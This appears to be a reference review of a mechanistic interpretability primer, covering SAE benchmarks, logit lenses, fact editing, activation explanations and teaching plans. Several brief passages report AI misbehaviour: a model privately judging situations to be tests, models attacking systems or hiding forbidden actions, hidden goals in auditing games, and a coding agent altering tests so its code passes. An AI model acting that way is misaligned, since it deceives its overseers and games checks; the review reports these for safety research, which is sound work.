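### The evidence since 2024

A feature could be useful even if the full reconstruction is poor. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this for 500 concepts taken from published labels of SAE features. They used two layers from each of two Google Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

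For each concept, another language model helped produce 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The detection test measured how well each method distinguished new texts with the concept from texts without it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the steering test, each method had to make Gemma include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model scored each answer for the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The combined score runs from 0 to 2 and is zero if any of the three scores is zero.

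| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that separates two groups of texts well does not necessarily change the model's output.

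When Wu and colleagues chose features using the training examples instead of the labels, SAEs did much better at detection but no better at steering. The improvement in detection shows that many labels described their features poorly, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the SAEs' low scores. But a simple classifier that counts words scored 0.914 on the same detection test, so a score of 0.917 isn't strong evidence that a feature captures a concept.

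Defenders of SAEs have since improved on those scores. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA on AxBench, which they call a partial rebuttal. The result suggests that the dictionaries contained useful directions that were not found in the first study. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting, and relying on labelled data gives up some of the advantage of SAEs, which were supposed to discover features without it.

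By then, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the leading groups, had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results. Smith, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had also published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks.

A more radical objection is that SAEs solve the wrong problem. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata believes, as a working hypothesis, that the neurons of large language models are mostly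 understandable too. The primer cites contrary evidence from a language model, where combinations of early neurons detected phrases such as "social security" that no single neuron picked out cleanly.

### Reading vectors as words

The logit lens, which an anonymous blogger introduced in 2020, needs no training at all. It multiplies the residual stream vector at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had skipped all the remaining layers:

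intermediate logits = x W_U

In the toy model from the first section, the embedding (1, 0) gives "Rome" the highest logit, 2. After the attention head, the vector is (1, 2) and "Paris" has the highest logit, 5. The feed-forward block then raises the logit for "Paris" to 6. The logit lens therefore shows the running total of the contributions that direct logit attribution lists separately.

*Week 1* of Northeastern University's course on interpretability shows the same process in a real sentence. For "Miles Davis plays the", the leading word changes from "thing" to "jazz", then "horn", and finally "trumpet".

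Such sequences are easy to overinterpret. Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that when a model translated from French to Chinese, the logit lens often showed English words in the middle layers. The model may work through English, but Northeastern warns of two other possible explanations. The unembedding matrix, which comes from training on mostly English text, may turn almost any vector into English words, or the pattern may come from the way the model splits text into tokens. Even if the vectors do represent English words, researchers would have to change them and observe the translation to show that the model uses them. The same objection applies to probes, and Ferrando and colleagues point out that the unembedding matrix can be regarded as a probe with one class per token.

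The logit lens also gives implausible results in some models, perhaps because early layers store information in a different form from the last one. The tuned lens (2023) addresses this by training a correction for each layer:

intermediate logits = (x A + b) W_U

The matrix A and the vector b translate the intermediate vector into a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. Researchers are still refining this kind of translation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, which builds a layer's translation from gradients averaged over many positions in text. Some positions give noisy gradients, so their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it was better at showing the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning.

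Patchscopes (2024) can produce whole sentences instead of single tokens. It uses activation patching to move a vector into a different prompt. For example, a researcher could take the vector at "France" and put it in place of X in "Tell me about X". The model's answer then describes what the vector contains. The researcher can also patch the vector into a different layer, or even a different model. However, the model that answers may add information that wasn't in the vector. If it mentions Paris, the original vector might have contained "Paris" or only "France".

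### Factual recall and editing

Research on how models recall facts combines locating and decoding. Given "LeBron James plays the sport of", a model should answer "basketball". Ferrando and colleagues summarise several studies that together suggest the following steps:

1. At "James", early feed-forward blocks add information about the person to the residual stream.
2. Early attention heads carry information about the relation, "plays the sport of", to the last position.
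3. Later attention heads extract the sport from the vector at "James" and write it at the last position.

Researchers located these steps by intervening on the model, then used decoding methods to find out what information was present at each one. A simple linear function can often recover an attribute, such as the sport, from the enriched vector at the name. Chughtai and colleagues (2024) found that some attention heads promote facts about the person regardless of the question, while others promote answers of the right type, such as sports. Both groups of heads promote the correct answer, so it gets the highest total score.

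Information in the prompt can contradict what the model has memorised. When a prompt contains the claim that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about the capital, some attention heads promote "London" and others promote "Warsaw". In 2023, Yu and colleagues identified both kinds of head from their effects on the difference between the two words' logits, and found that strengthening either kind shifted the model's answer toward the word it promotes.

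In 2022, Meng and colleagues developed a method for correcting a fact by changing the weights of the feed-forward blocks that seem to supply it. But Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact more precisely did not reliably lead to better edits, and that changing other parts of the network could work about as well. One likely reason is that patching identifies where a model normally gets the information, while an edit only has to add the new fact somewhere before the later heads use it. Editing can also damage other knowledge and worsen the model's general performance. The primer reports these problems, which give reason to doubt that finding a mechanism tells one how to fix it.

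### Putting internal states into words

In its conclusion, the primer calls using language models to put internal states into words a promising direction, especially when combined with methods that check the explanations, although the early evidence was poor. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe what neurons in GPT-2 XL respond to, but a later study found that the neurons had no causal influence over the concepts in the descriptions. Other studies found that models' explanations of their own answers were often plausible but didn't reflect how the models had reached those answers.

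Those experiments prompted existing models, but researchers have since trained models for this task. In December 2025, Anthropic presented Activation Oracles, language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a researcher to ask the right question. It uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. This works like an SAE, except that text takes the place of the short list of active features.

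The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a description could include a false statement that does not worsen the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested. In a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers checked such findings with independent methods, much as the primer had recommended. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without.

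Anthropic has since made this kind of safety work a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding a network's mechanisms to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. The team also investigates incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, because the explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking"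 when it acted.

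## How well does it serve a newcomer in 2026?

The two best-documented uses of the primer in teaching both combine it with practical work. In September 2025 Neel Nanda published advice for people entering mechanistic interpretability, recommending at most a month of full-time study, or about 200 hours, before starting small research projects. In one exercise the learner gives a language model the primer as context, describes a technique, asks the model for feedback, and revises until the description is right. Models tend to flatter their users, so Nanda suggests presenting the description as someone else's work and asking what that person missed.

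Nanda considers four techniques essential and two optional. The primer covers all six:

| Technique | Nanda's rating | Section of the primer | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | essential | 3.2.2 | two pages |
| Linear probes | essential | 4.1 | one page |
| Using sparse autoencoders | essential | 4.2 | two to three pages |
| Maximally activating examples | essential | 4.3 | one paragraph |
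| Steering vectors | optional | 4.2 | one paragraph |
| Direct logit attribution | optional | 3.2.1 | one page |

The paragraph on maximally activating examples, the texts to which a neuron or feature responds most strongly, is too short for a beginner. Ferrando and colleagues warn that such examples can create "interpretability illusions", but they don't describe the experiment behind the warning. Nanda (2024) describes it in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. Researchers looked up the top examples for a single unit in BERT in several datasets. The examples within each dataset had a clear pattern, but the pattern differed between datasets, so anyone who checked only one would have reached a confident but wrong conclusion. Nanda attributes this to the unit partly overlapping with several features, with each dataset bringing out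 different ones.

### In university courses

Northeastern University (2026) assigned the primer for 13 January in Neural Mechanics, a course in which PhD students from other fields work with computer scientists on research papers. The stated purpose is "establishing shared vocabulary", which makes sense for such mixed teams. That week, students also use a no-code logit lens tool to reproduce the finding about English words in a model's middle layers. In later weeks, they return to patching, probes, attribution and circuits through the original papers.

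Neither recommendation is fully independent. Nanda supervised Ferrando, and Sarti, who co-wrote the primer, joined the work of Northeastern's Bau Lab, which supplies the course's mentors, in 2026. Northeastern University's *Gabriele Sarti* profile gives only the year, so Sarti may have arrived after the lab chose the readings. Alex Loftus, named in the primer's acknowledgements, has since written a paper with Sarti and David Bau. These connections are a reason to look at what other teachers do, though they don't make the recommendations wrong.

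Several courses go straight to original papers. Geva and Gottesman's *Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Tel Aviv University, 2025) assigns two main papers in most weeks and provides coding exercises with solutions for the first five weeks. One of the papers is Geva's own work on feed-forward blocks as memories, which the primer summarises in a paragraph. Saarland University's seminar (2025) also used original papers, and marked which sections of the longest ones students had to read. Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* (2026) uses original papers and narrower reviews instead of the primer.

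Four courses are too few to show how common either approach is. The Tel Aviv and Saarland courses expect students to have a background in language processing or machine learning, so those students probably have less need for an overview. None of the four courses cites a study of whether reading the primer helps people learn. Northeastern has invited Neural Mechanics students to join a study of the course's learning outcomes, but the course schedule gives no results, and such a study would not isolate the effect of one reading.

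### The alternatives

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou et al., 2024) is a survey for beginners that includes a comparison with the primer. It classifies the primer as organised by technique and focused on mechanistic interpretability, with applications "not a focus" and a "brief" discussion of future research. This is mostly fair. The primer reports applications, such as editing facts and detecting false statements, but they are scattered through section 5. The label "mechanistic" fits less well, since the primer covers input attribution in detail, a topic that has no section in the review.

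Rai and colleagues organise their survey by task, which helps a reader who has a question but doesn't know which method to use. The survey gives one workflow for "targeted" studies, which check whether a model represents a known property, and another for "open-ended" studies, where the reader doesn't know what to look for. It illustrates the first with probes and the second with SAEs. The primer explains probes and SAEs but leaves the reader to choose between them.

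Rai and colleagues are also more exact about the logit lens. Their formula applies layer normalisation before the unembedding matrix, while the primer's description leaves it out. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the learned weights can change which token has the highest logit, though dividing by the standard deviation can't. Someone who programs the logit lens from the primer alone may get different top tokens from someone who uses a standard tool.

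Two other surveys suit different purposes. Bereska and Gavves's *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) is better for a reader who wants to know how the research might reduce risks from AI. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) is more useful for choosing a research topic. It separates reverse engineering, where researchers work out what a component does, from concept-based work, where they start with a concept and look for the components that represent it. It also discusses how to check the resulting explanations.

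ARENA, a free set of coding exercises, complements all these surveys. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) lists exercises on probes, steering, SAEs, the indirect object circuit and building a transformer, among other topics. For learning about SAEs and activation patching, Nanda preferred ARENA's mix of explanation and code to research papers.

### Three objections

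The most obvious objection is that the primer has no exercises, so a reader can follow every equation and still be unable to run an experiment. Nanda's feedback exercise helps with understanding, but it doesn't replace programming, and Nanda also expects learners to be able to code each essential technique on a small model such as GPT-2 Small. The feedback can also repeat the primer's errors. For example, a model that relies on the notation table in appendix A could mark correct matrix shapes as wrong. ARENA provides most of the missing practice, so the lack of exercises matters only to someone who uses the primer alone.

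The dense citations are a more serious problem. One paragraph about unusually large entries in the residual stream cites 12 papers. But the citations also make the primer good for looking things up, especially because the bibliography gives the page where each work is cited. A newcomer who comes across an unfamiliar paper can find it there and turn to the relevant explanation.

But a citation sometimes stands in for an explanation the reader needs. The primer describes how to patch a single direction in a vector, and later cites work by Makelov, Lange and colleagues for the general point that interventions can have "second-order effects". Nanda's list explains the problem they found, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is 1 for French prompts and −1 for English ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but any other value would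 change the output. A researcher patches the direction u = (1, 1)/√2 from a French run, where the vector is (1, 0), into an English run, where it is (−1, 0):

patched vector = (−1, 0) + [(1, 0) · u − (−1, 0) · u] u = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, so the output changes. In normal runs the first entry has no effect and the second never changes, but the researcher might conclude from this result that the model uses this direction to represent the language. Methods that search for directions automatically, such as distributed alignment search, can find combinations like this. Northeastern's *Actionable Interpretability* has a whole session on this illusion and the one in BERT.

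The third objection comes from Nanda's own advice not to spend months on papers before writing any code. The primer's main text is only about 32 pages, so it doesn't have to take long to read, but following its citations could take much longer. Section 5, the catalogue of known mechanisms, takes up about a third of the text and could lead a conscientious reader through hundreds of papers. In Nanda's exercise, learners avoid this by using the primer to check what they already understand.

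### What has changed since October 2024

The biggest omission is reasoning models, which write out their working, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. OpenAI released its first one only a month before version 3 of the primer. Most of the primer's methods explain a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Applied to the last token of a long solution, direct logit attribution might show that an attention head copied "42" from an earlier line, but not how the model arrived at 42. Gradients don't solve this, because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, and ordinary gradients can't pass through that choice. Nanda therefore thinks many existing methods need a major rethink.

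In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues remove part of a model's written reasoning, let the model continue from that point many times, and see how the rest changes. *New ARENA material* (2026) teaches this method through a guided replication. If 90% of runs reach the right answer with a certain sentence and 50% without it, the sentence raises accuracy by 40 percentage points. This resembles the older method of removing a word from the prompt, except that the model fills the gap with a natural replacement. It also has a weakness similar to self-repair, since the model may write the same step again in different words. Methods for studying a single forward pass remain useful, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

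The primer also has little on AI agents that do interpretability research. It gives one sentence to MAIA, a 2024 system that automates tasks such as explaining neurons. By September 2025, Nanda was reporting that basic agents could solve auditing games, in which investigators look for a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. ARENA now has learners build a small version of Petri, a tool that uses an AI investigator to test another model through long conversations.

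Coding agents also change which skills a beginner needs most. ARENA used to advise learners to work without AI coding help. It now encourages more learners to use that help and to complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. ARENA's announcement warns that a coding agent may alter a test so that its own code passes. One exercise therefore asks learners to work out why a steering experiment failed, a skill they will need when an agent writes the code.

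SAEs have become less central. In 2024 Nanda called them one of the most promising tools in the field and recommended Gated SAEs, which Nanda's team had developed. By September 2025, Nanda regarded small improvements to SAE design as a fad that was nearly over, but still considered SAEs useful for exploring behaviour when researchers don't know what they are looking for. The disappointing test results of 2025 support this view. A newcomer can skip the primer's equations for SAE variants, since Nanda's essential list only requires code that uses a trained SAE. The primer also predates attribution graphs and models trained to describe their own activations.

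Advice in this field ages quickly. About a year and a half after publishing a reading list, Nanda wrote that it "direly needs an update". The primer's explanations of transformers, patching and probes should stay useful longer than such a list, because they describe calculations that researchers still use.

### The software list

Section 6 of the primer describes about 30 tools as they stood in October 2024, and the 2026 teaching materials show only a few of them in current use. Northeastern's students use Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. NNsight lets researchers experiment on large models hosted on remote servers, and the Bau Lab is still developing the National Deep Inference Fabric, the computing service it uses. For the other tools, including the widely used TransformerLens, a newcomer should check the date of the latest release and whether it supports the model they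 want to study. The list also lacks circuit-tracer, a newer attribution-graph library that ARENA teaches. ARENA tests its notebooks, so a newcomer who starts there is less likely to lose days to outdated software.

### A plan for the first month

The following plan is this reference's own suggestion and is untested. It is meant for someone who is studying full-time and has some experience with Python and machine learning.

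| Week | Read closely | Code | Newer work to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Section 2 | A transformer from scratch, then the sum in equation 10 for GPT-2 Small | Northeastern's logit lens exercise (2026) |
| 2 | Section 3.2 | Direct logit attribution and patching on the indirect object task | *Circuit Tracing* (2025) |
| 3 | Section 4.1, section 4.2 up to the SAE variants, and the paragraph on maximally activating examples | A probe, a steering vector and a trained SAE | *AxBench* (2025) |
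| 4 | The parts of section 5 that bear on a small project | The project | *Thought Anchors* (2025) |

In week 1, a learner who adds up the 157 terms of equation 10 will not get GPT-2's real logits at first, because Section 2 leaves out biases (constants that GPT-2 adds in its blocks) and position embeddings (vectors it adds to mark word order). Finding the missing terms is a good test of whether the learner understands the architecture.

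The indirect object identification task suits week 2 because its main results are known. The average logit difference should be close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported, though it will vary somewhat with the prompts. The learner should read Heimersheim and Nanda's guide before starting, then patch in both directions.

Nanda suggests building a happiness vector in week 3. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, then subtracts the average middle-layer vector of the sad prompts from that of the happy ones. Adding a multiple of this difference to GPT-2 Small's residual stream should make its text happier, which another language model can score. The effect depends heavily on the multiple, so the learner needs to try several. Random labels provide a control for the probe.

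Nanda also advises leaving each prompt's first token out of the averages, for a reason the primer explains in section 5.1.3. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to attend to something. It often attends to the first token, where its output-value part produces almost nothing. The residual stream vector at such an "attention sink" can be very large. In a ten-token prompt, a first-token vector 50 times as long as each of the others would make up about 85% of the average if all ten pointed the same way. This is a good example of how a learner can use section 5 to look up something odd that appears in an experiment.

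Projects in week 4 should take one to five days. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small trained networks with starter notebooks, including a network that counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. The learner works out how the network does this, predicts what a patch should change, and runs the patch. Someone more interested in reasoning models could do ARENA's *Thought Anchors* exercises instead.

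The learner can use sections 3.1 and 6 as an index throughout the month, apart from the short explanations of gradient × input and contrastive attribution, which are useful background for week 2. At the end of each week, they can apply Nanda's feedback exercise to the techniques they have just coded. A part-time learner can spread the plan over two or three months, as long as they keep the reading and coding together.
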